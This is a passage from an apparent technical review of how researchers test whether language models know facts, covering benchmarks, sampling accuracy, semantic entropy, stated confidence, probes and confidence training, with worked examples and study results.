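Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave an early version of the definition, in which a model knows a fact if it can pass a cloze test, filling the blank in a sentence that expresses the fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". They measured how highly each model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. On 305 questions reworded as cloze sentences, the largest model, BERT-large, put the right word in its top ten 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a supervised system built for the task.

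Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template by hand for each type of fact, and found that other templates sometimes worked better or worse. They argued that a model's score is a lower bound on what it knows, because a better template might bring out more facts. But the score can also be too high, because it can include facts that the model gets right only when the sentence stands alone, and so does not answer reliably. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording, and its accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested the effect of placing a wrong word before the sentence, such as "Talk?" before a statement about birds.

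Current benchmarks ask ordinary questions and let the model write its own answer. The Parametric test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) asks for a short name, number or term, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer. It includes only facts that Wikipedia supports, which the model has probably seen in training. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to 1,000 for *SimpleQA Verified*, partly by removing near-duplicates. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in their comparison, with 55.3% of the answers right.

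*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In about March 2026, the highest accuracy listed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was 56%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The firm then removed the questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68% in autumn 2026. Because the new version is harder, the 12-point gain understates the improvement.

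Reliability is a separate problem, even for easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of such questions that a model gets right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. The requirement is strict because a model with a 95% chance of being right on each independent attempt gets ten out of ten only about 60% of the time.

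### Why greedy and sampled answers give different labels

Two invented questions show how greedy correctness and sampling accuracy can differ. Every answer is a single token, so greedy decoding always picks the most probable one.

- **Lighthouse question:** the right answer has a probability of 30%, and four wrong answers have 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%.
- **Opera question:** the right answer has a probability of 45%, and two wrong answers have 50% and 5%.

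Greedy decoding gets the lighthouse question right and the opera question wrong, but sampling gives the right answer more often for the opera question. With a cut-off of 0.4 for sampling accuracy, the opera question counts as known and the lighthouse question as unknown, the reverse of the greedy labels. The labels differ because greedy correctness depends only on whether the right answer is the most probable one, while sampling accuracy depends only on how probable it is.

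For single-token answers, a sampling accuracy above 0.5 guarantees that the greedy answer is right, because no wrong answer can be more probable. Below 0.5, whether the greedy answer is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. The guarantee doesn't hold for longer answers, because the probability of a right answer can be split between several wordings, as in the Halvensund example.

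Temperature connects the two tests. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lower temperatures favor the leading answer more and more, and greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero. The right answers then have these probabilities:

| Question | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 |
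| Opera | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |

So "sampling accuracy" covers several measures, and a researcher has to report both the temperature and the cut-off. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, but several later studies used 0.5.

Researchers also have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of draws. If the true probability of a right answer is p, the share of right answers in n independent draws has a standard error of

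√(p(1 − p)/n).

With ten draws, the standard error for the opera question is 0.16, so the measured share of right answers will often be 0.3 or 0.6 instead of 0.45. If a question counts as known when more than half of the answers are right, it needs at least six right answers out of ten to pass. The opera question should count as unknown, but it passes 26% of the time, and two researchers who run the same test on the same model will label the question differently 39% of the time. The lighthouse question is further from the cut-off and passes only 5% of the time.

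Sampling can also label a known question as unknown. A question with a true probability of 0.55 should count as known, but the model gives at least six correct answers in ten draws only about half the time. More draws reduce these errors slowly. With 100 draws, the opera question still gets the wrong label 13% of the time, and it takes about 250 to cut this to 5%. Some of the disagreement between sampling accuracy and other tests is therefore noise, especially when many questions lie close to the cut-off.

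### Guesses, wording and grading

A right answer can also be luck. If a model knows a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance g of success, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

On a test with four options, 55% accuracy therefore corresponds to 40% known. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't identify which answers were guesses. For open questions, g is also hard to estimate. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ranks answers by how common they are for each type of fact, which shows how accurate a model could be without knowing anything about the particular subject.

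Asking a question repeatedly makes it less likely that lucky guesses will pass for knowledge. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, but six or more of ten random guesses are right only 2% of the time. This works only if the model guesses independently in each sample. A model that answers "actor" for every person it knows nothing about will be right all ten times when the person is an actor.

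Whether a model guesses depends partly on how the request is worded. When the research group Epoch AI asked models the bare questions from SimpleQA Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to the group's *SimpleQA Verified* page. Epoch AI then added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Among the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

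A test that counts every declined question as unknown therefore partly measures caution. Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 50.9% of all questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%, but when they attempted an answer, they were right 53.8% and 54.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It probably declined the harder ones, so its accuracy on those would have been below 54%, but above zero. Asking for guesses reveals some of those right answers, but it also produces more answers that are right by luck.

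Grading also adds errors. After Haas and colleagues had narrowed SimpleQA down to 1,218 questions, they removed another 145 (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Wei and colleagues had estimated that only 3% of the full set was faulty. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because Haas and colleagues favored keeping questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a question with a wrong reference answer is likely to be among them.

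They also found that the grader was too strict about numbers. It rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. When they gave the grader an acceptable range for each number, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. Sampling more answers doesn't fix such errors. If the answer key is wrong, the grader rejects the right answer every time, so a fact that the model always gets right has a sampling accuracy of zero.

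### Degrees of knowledge

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* deals with the weakness of single answers by varying both the prompt and the decoding. For each fact, the researchers wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. Under every prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The model was PaLM 2-S. They then sorted the facts into four categories and measured how well the model answered test questions from each category after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples:

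| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | 1.8% |

The fine-tuning examples didn't include the test questions, so the model had to rely mostly on what it had learned before. The categories predicted its later answers well, which is evidence that they capture more than chance. The researchers also used P(True) on the reference answers to label the same share of facts as unknown. After fine-tuning, the model answered more of these facts correctly than those labeled unknown by sampling, so the sampling labels were better by this standard. But the standard is behavioral, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no ground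 truth about what a model really knows.

The top category depends only on greedy answers. If the invented probabilities held under all ten prompts, the lighthouse question would be HighlyKnown and the opera question WeaklyKnown. But when sampling at the study's temperature, the model would give the right answer slightly less often to the lighthouse question than to the opera question.

A fact can also be classed as WeaklyKnown through lucky guesses. The researchers assume that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. In one of their examples, the question is what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The greedy answers include "Film director" and "Actor", and the samples include "Musician" and the right answer, "Journalist". A model that guesses common occupations could produce the same list. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, at least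 one of 160 samples will almost certainly be right.

The number of prompts affects the labels too. If the greedy answer is right under 95% of all possible prompts, the fact will be labeled HighlyKnown 60% of the time with ten random prompts but only 36% with 20. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 20 prompts and the same four categories, while *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses three categories (always right, sometimes right and never right). So "HighlyKnown" means slightly different things in different studies.

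### How semantic entropy works

Sampling agreement assumes that a model gives consistent answers when it knows and scattered ones when it doesn't. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues use. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) calculates it by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other, and computing the entropy from the total probability of each group. "Vienna" and "a city in Austria" stay in separate groups because the first implies the second but not the reverse.

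If p(c) is the probability of group c, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In the Halvensund example, the model can give four answers: "Korrin" (40%), "The Velm" (28%), "Velm" (25%) and "The Korrin" (7%). Counted separately, these give an entropy of 1.26. Grouping them by river gives 53% for the Velm and 47% for the Korrin, with an entropy of 0.69. The difference of 0.57 came only from wording.

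Entropy doesn't depend on which group is right. It is 1.54 for the lighthouse question and 0.86 for the opera question, so the model looks more certain on the opera question, where its greedy answer is wrong.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) generalizes this limit by dividing the total uncertainty about an answer's meaning into two parts. The first is the spread of answers from a single given model, which is what semantic entropy measures. The second is uncertainty about which model is right, given the training data. Estimating it requires averaging over many possible models, which is very hard for models with billions of parameters. If a model has learned something false, sampling it repeatedly cannot show that a different model would have answered differently.

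### Errors that the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that a model gives consistently from those that vary between samples. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

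Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of their mistakes. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes, but did not test either explanation.

They then compared how well different scores separated right answers from each type of error. The two sets for each model had equal numbers of errors and equal numbers of right answers. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions:

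| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Answer probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The drop for semantic entropy is largely built into the design. The researchers selected errors on which 15 samples agreed, then scored them by how much ten samples disagreed. Nearly all of these errors must therefore have an entropy close to zero, while some right answers have more. The result still shows that no cut-off for agreement can separate these errors from right answers. The declines for the other scores are more informative because the definition of the errors did not require them.

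Self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. This fits the account of the missing uncertainty, since a second model can provide evidence that more samples from the first cannot. When Tan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B's science answers through Llama 3.1 70B and combined probes on both models, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

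A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer, so Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model can answer correctly. They counted a question as known if the greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5 all matched the reference answer. They then asked the known questions again in two different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the weaker student only needs to pass. The second prompt includes deliberate spelling mistakes.

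Simhi and colleagues tested versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters. For each wrong answer in the new setting, they measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the next most probable token, and by semantic entropy. They chose the cut-offs that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

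These errors don't look random. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by token probability, 27% of the confident errors made in either setting were made in both. For random sets of wrong answers of the same size, the overlap was less than 4%. The grading is a weaker part of the evidence, because exact matching had rejected synonyms and other variants of right answers. Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to exclude such cases. They describe the filter as very harsh, so the remaining errors are probably real.

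A model can therefore give the same wrong answer repeatedly, or give a correct answer only some of the time. For this reason, *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is, instead of treating low certainty as a sign of ignorance.

### Can sampling accuracy avoid these problems?

Defenders of the behavioral view can reply that repeated errors are a problem for sampling agreement as a test of knowledge, but not for sampling accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer 15 times, its agreement is perfect but its accuracy is zero, so the accuracy test correctly classifies the question as unknown. This reply works for Tan and colleagues' results, but it requires an answer key, which a researcher with a benchmark has and a deployed system facing a new question doesn't. Sampling accuracy also gives the same score of zero to a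 model that has learned something false and one that guesses at random, so agreement is still needed to distinguish them.

The errors that Simhi and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because the models had first passed a test of sampling accuracy with six right answers out of six. Part of the explanation may be that six answers are a small sample. A model that is right in 80% of samples gets five out of five about a third of the time. The prompt about Alice and Bob might also lead the model to write what a weak student would say, though this wouldn't explain the errors in the child's setting.

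A better defense is to require right answers under varied prompts, as the four graded categories do. A question that the model answers correctly in a plain prompt but not in the child's setting would then be labeled MaybeKnown. But the label depends on which prompts the researcher includes, and the behavioral definition doesn't specify them. A developer can choose prompts that resemble what users write, which makes the label useful for that product but not a general fact about the model.

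Even with well-chosen prompts, a lack of right answers is weaker evidence than their presence. If a model gives the right answer in 1% of samples, there is a one in five chance that it won't appear in any of 160 samples, and some right answers, like "Volvo Buses", don't appear even in 1,000.

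## The view that a model knows what it can report knowing

On the self-report view, a model knows an answer if it can give the answer and reliably report that it knows it. This is stricter than the behavioral view, because a model that answers correctly but reports doubt doesn't count as knowing the answer. Someone who asks a deployed model a single question has no answer key and probably won't pay for 100 samples, but they can still ask the model how sure it is.

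Because self-report needs only text output, outsiders can use it to compare closed commercial models with open ones. Scale Labs, for example, uses stated confidence to calculate a calibration error for each model tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Any reader who sees "I'm about 60% sure" can also decide to check the answer, whereas a probe's output helps only the people who run the probe.

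Another argument for this view is that being honest about one's limits seems to require accurate reports. A system that presents guesses and established facts in the same tone misleads its readers, even if most of its answers are right. A good internal estimate doesn't help them if the system never expresses it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a physician a diagnosis with a stated confidence of 95% when it is right only 40% of the time.

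That 95% may reflect an internal estimate that is too high, in which case even a faithful report misleads. Or the internal estimate may be accurate, but the stated number doesn't match it. Much of the research on verbalized confidence is about which of these happens.

### Early verdicts and recent scores

Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could learn to state calibrated probabilities for its answers to arithmetic questions. Later researchers simply asked models to state their confidence as a number, and disagreed about how useful that number was. Kim and Kang summarize the dispute in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. Xiong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that agreement among sampled answers was a better signal than stated confidence.

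Both can be right if one judges the signals by calibration and the other by discrimination. In Ghosh and colleagues' Qwen2.5 results, too, one signal was better calibrated and the other discriminated better.

Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and, for each answer, the probability that it was correct. It used the Brier score, on which lower is better and guessing at random while always stating 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 0.103 each, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

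The best models were further from the volunteer than these scores suggest, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The confidence levels it gave improved on that score by 28%. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, would have scored 0.208 with the same strategy, and improved on that by about half. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative about individual questions, although this was one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

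A quarter of the questions were about facts a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on these, though they guessed right far more often. They seem to have used the number to signal ignorance rather than to estimate their chance of being right.

A model that scores well on one set of questions may not score well on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models 34 questions about images of charts and tables, each in three versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time but stated an average confidence of 97.8%. Claude Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time and stated an average confidence of 89.3%. GPT-5.6-sol was also right 97.1% of the time and stated an average of 97.9%, but this close match doesn't show that it was less confident on the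 questions it got wrong.

Newer generations of models show some signs of progress. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence more closely than their predecessors' verdicts did. But the verdict and the stated confidence are both outputs of the same model, so they can agree and both be wrong. Newer models are also not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse in ConfidenceBench than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

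### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

A model generates a stated confidence token by token, like any other text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues tested two hypotheses about where the stated confidence comes from. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates its answer only when the prompt asks for a rating. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer automatically while producing it, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked.

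These hypotheses make different predictions because each token position in a language model can draw only on earlier positions. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B a TriviaQA question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, then the request for a rating. At the line break, the model has processed the question and answer but not the request. If the activations there influence the rating, the model started evaluating its answer before processing the request.

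The first experiment used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs. Here the direction separated cases where the model stated high confidence from cases where it stated low confidence. Adding it at the line break raised the later confidence rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model first stores an evaluation and then retrieves it. Steering the token right after the line break had no effect.

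Next, the researchers replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer assess its answer. The confidence rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back part of the confidence. Replacing only the line break's activations with an average partly disrupted the rating.

The line break might store the content of the answer rather than an evaluation of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the line break's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence case, and activations from a high-confidence case raised the rating of a low-confidence one, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. These shifts were larger than those caused by swaps between cases with similar confidence.

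Finally, they blocked the paths that carry information between positions. With a short prompt, blocking the path from the question and answer to the final colon changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed about 21%.

The experiments give strong evidence that the model evaluates its answer early, but weaker evidence that it does nothing later. Blocking left most ratings unchanged, and Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route, not the only one. With their longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break had no effect. They suggest that the information travelled instead through the more than 100 tokens of instructions in between. The model can also use the question and answer while processing those tokens, so it could do some of the evaluation there, after the request.

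Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%. The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, in the restoring and swapping tests.

Stated confidence also predicts whether a model will reject its own answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues tested what predicts which of Gemma 3 27B's wrong answers the model later marks as wrong. Token probabilities did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Stated confidence reached 0.74, and the activations at the line break did better still. Stated confidence therefore expresses only part of what the model has stored about its answer.

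### Whether confidence affects what a model does

A model could produce plausible confidence ratings that are unrelated to its other behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses abstention to test whether the two are connected. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

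In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled it to match accuracy on separate questions, and called the result calibrated confidence. They asked for verbalized confidence in a separate prompt. In the second phase, they added an option to abstain and told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

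GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's activations. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Part of this effect follows from how the researchers found the steering direction. They contrasted cases in which an answer beat the abstention option by a wide margin with cases in which it barely did. Steering along that direction should change how often the model abstains, whatever else the direction represents.

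Steering Gemma toward high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so it got roughly half of the additional questions right. The steered state therefore strongly affected whether Gemma answered, but was only weakly connected to whether it knew the answer.

In a fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain below a given level of confidence. Higher levels led to more abstention, but the models didn't apply them literally. When told to abstain below 46%, GPT-4o still abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%, according to the fitted curve.

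Verbalized and calibrated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other, although verbalized confidence was the worse predictor of whether the answer was right. Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in verbalized confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence. The other confidence measure could not explain 27 and 45 of those percentage points, respectively. The researchers conclude that the two measures are partly independent readings of a richer internal state, and that each loses information.

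This supports part of the self-report view, because a stated confidence that predicts the model's later decisions, even after controlling for token probabilities, is unlikely to be mere imitation of how confident people write. But the activations that explained both measures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so a report can accurately reflect those activations and still be a poor guide to what the model knows.

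### Why reports diverge from the other tests

One reason is that stated confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B to identify food in photographs and state its confidence. On clean images, it was right 99% of the time. On very dark ones, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance for four options, but average stated confidence was still 87%. That average stayed between 87% and 90% across all 19 image conditions. The model's average token probability also barely fell on dark images, so in this case its internal signal was too high as well.

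Instruction tuning seems to make bunching worse. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the stated confidence of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged at most 52% on each of four question sets, while that of the instruction-tuned version averaged 88%.

Greedy decoding can also hide differences in the confidence a model reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model asked for its confidence gives "95" a probability of 0.90 and "50" a probability of 0.10 on one question, and 0.55 and 0.45 on another. With greedy decoding, it will state 95 both times, but its average answer over many samples would be 90.5 for the first question and 74.75 for the second.

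The measured gap between stated confidence and other tests also depends on the protocol. Ratings from Ghosh and colleagues' three formats barely agreed, and Kim and Kang found that how token probabilities are measured matters just as much. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and grade the same, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. They tested each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions.

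| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence looks better than token probability in one setup and worse in the other, even though the answers are identical. In eight of the 20 combinations, the ranking of the two measures reversed by more than chance could explain. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instructions, so two researchers can reach opposite conclusions even if neither asks for confidence in the prompt they use to read the token probability. The average token probability also rose from 0.15 to 0.73, so a cut-off chosen in one setup would be useless in the other.

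Kim and Kang also gave the models answers from other sources and had them state their confidence in each. On TriviaQA, confidence was 15 percentage points higher for a correct answer in the benchmark's standard wording than for an equally correct alternative name. Across the four question sets, confidence was only 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it was higher for the wrong answer. Wording can therefore affect these ratings more than correctness does. The standard wording was much closer to how the models answer, so familiarity may explain part of the 15-point difference.

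Miao and Ungar propose a deeper cause: stated confidence and accuracy lie along separate directions in the model's activations. They trained one linear probe to predict how often Qwen2.5 7B would solve a problem in 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean they were the same and 0 that they were at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a good report but fails to express it.

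The low cosine is weak evidence for this. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.017 for 3,600 dimensions, roughly the size of this model's hidden states. A value near zero therefore only shows that the directions are not specially aligned. Two probes at right angles can also give correlated outputs if the activations tend to vary along both directions together. Miao and Ungar provide more convincing evidence in a further analysis, where the directions that predicted one quantity explained at most 6% of the variation in the other.

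Miao and Ungar's result concerns forecasts of success, so it may not conflict with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues, who studied ratings of completed answers, that Gemma stores an evaluation of its answer and reports part of it. Miao and Ungar asked for a rating before the model had answered and told it not to solve the problem, so there was no answer to evaluate. The models also differed in size, and Miao and Ungar tested none above 8 billion parameters.

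Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning interferes with confidence. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations in high- and low-confidence cases, and the same difference for high and low accuracy. The cosine between these two differences was up to 0.26 when the model only had to give a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Actual reasoning therefore can't explain the reversal, though being told to solve the problem might.

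### Training reports to match sampled answers

If a model's samples are a better guide to what it knows than its reports are, a developer can try to train the reports to match the samples. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of TriviaQA questions but got 57.2% of them right. Its reports had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance.

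For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model and set a target confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% if none were to 95% if all were. Although the method's name refers to self-consistency, the targets reflect how often the answers were correct, not how often they agreed. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most frequent answer, followed by the target confidence.

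The registered plan was to train only on questions where the most frequent answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. The attempt failed. On new questions, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%, and the plan's rules required stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could fit the training data well by always stating a high number.

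Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain didn't come from practice with the format. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The registered plan did not include this experiment, and the results come from a single training run on one small model.

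The trained model gave almost only two confidence levels. It gave 95% on 498 questions, of which it got 77.1% right, and 5% on 494 questions, of which it got 22.3% right. The first level was therefore about 18 percentage points too high and the second about 17 too low. In effect, the model was only predicting whether its answer was right or wrong, and about 77% of these predictions were correct. This probably reflects the training data, in which the model's ten sampled answers were either all right or all wrong on 85% of the questions.

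Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the reports. Some of the increase in AUROC may come from answers that were easier to judge. Cacioli also compares the trained report with the sampling accuracy it was trained to match, which had an AUROC of 0.999. That isn't a realistic target for a report, because it comes from comparing the grade of one answer with the grades of ten more answers to the same question, which requires the answer key.

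### Does training make a report more truthful?

One argument that trained reports still express what a model knows is that the model had the relevant information before it was trained to report it. Before that training, a probe on a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B predicted whether the model's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.837, far better than the model's own reports did. If training connects the reports to this information, they express more of what the model already represented. People also learn to state probabilities from feedback. A weather forecaster who has learned to say "70%" only when it rains on 70% of such days still reports a belief about the weather.

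The argument against this view is that the target for training reports comes from another test. Once a developer has trained reports to match sampling accuracy, agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence that the model knows something. Miao and Ungar's remedy for poor reports is a clear example. They use a probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then steer the activations until the model's stated confidence matches the estimate. For Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points, but the confidence the model states to users is now the probe's estimate.

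The forecaster comparison holds only if the trained report depends on the model's evaluation of its answer. The model might instead have learned which kinds of questions it usually gets wrong, and Cacioli acknowledges that surface features of the questions could explain the result. Repeating the swap experiment on the trained model would help distinguish these explanations. If activations copied from a low-confidence answer still lowered the model's reported confidence, training would have improved how the model expresses an evaluation it already had.

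Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, provide more direct evidence about what such training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' predictions tracked their actual accuracy. In other domains, the predictions tracked how concentrated a model's answers were, whether or not they were right. The models learned to track this concentration early in training, and the ability carried over to new sets of questions. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data.

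Outside its training data, a trained report may therefore do what sampling agreement does while needing only a single run. It can alert users when the model's answers would vary between runs, which the untrained reports of small models rarely do. But like sampling agreement, it would give high confidence to an error that the model makes every time.

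## The view that a trained predictor can tell what a model knows

A model's stated confidence depends on how it puts its estimate into words. A trained knowledge head avoids this step by predicting, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. If such a head is accurate enough, we could label an answer as known to the model when the head predicts that the model will get it right.

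### How sampled answers become a training target

Most later heads follow the one that Kadavath and colleagues built in 2022, which learned from 30 graded samples per question, each labeled "I know" or "I don't know". The training loss was cross-entropy. If p is the head's output, an "I know" example costs −ln p and an "I don't know" example costs −ln(1 − p). When k of n sampled answers are right, the total loss for the question is

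L(p) = −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p).

The derivative of the loss, −k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p), is zero at p = k/n. With 20 right answers out of 30, the loss is lowest at p = 0.67. Training on yes-or-no labels therefore teaches the head to predict a graded value, the question's sampling accuracy.

If the head can't distinguish two questions, it has to give both the same p. Suppose the model gets one right in all 30 samples and the other in none. The same calculation then gives the lowest total loss at p = 0.5. That output is correct as an average over similar-looking questions but far off for each of them.

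Kadavath and colleagues used unusually large batches of 7,680 examples because the individual labels are noisy. They also considered training the model to write its chance of success as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains.

The term P(IK) now has several meanings. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses it for a small classifier on the last hidden state of a frozen model that processes images and text. Kumaran and colleagues use it for sampling accuracy, the share of right answers among 20 samples, which involves no predictor.

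### Results within and outside the training data

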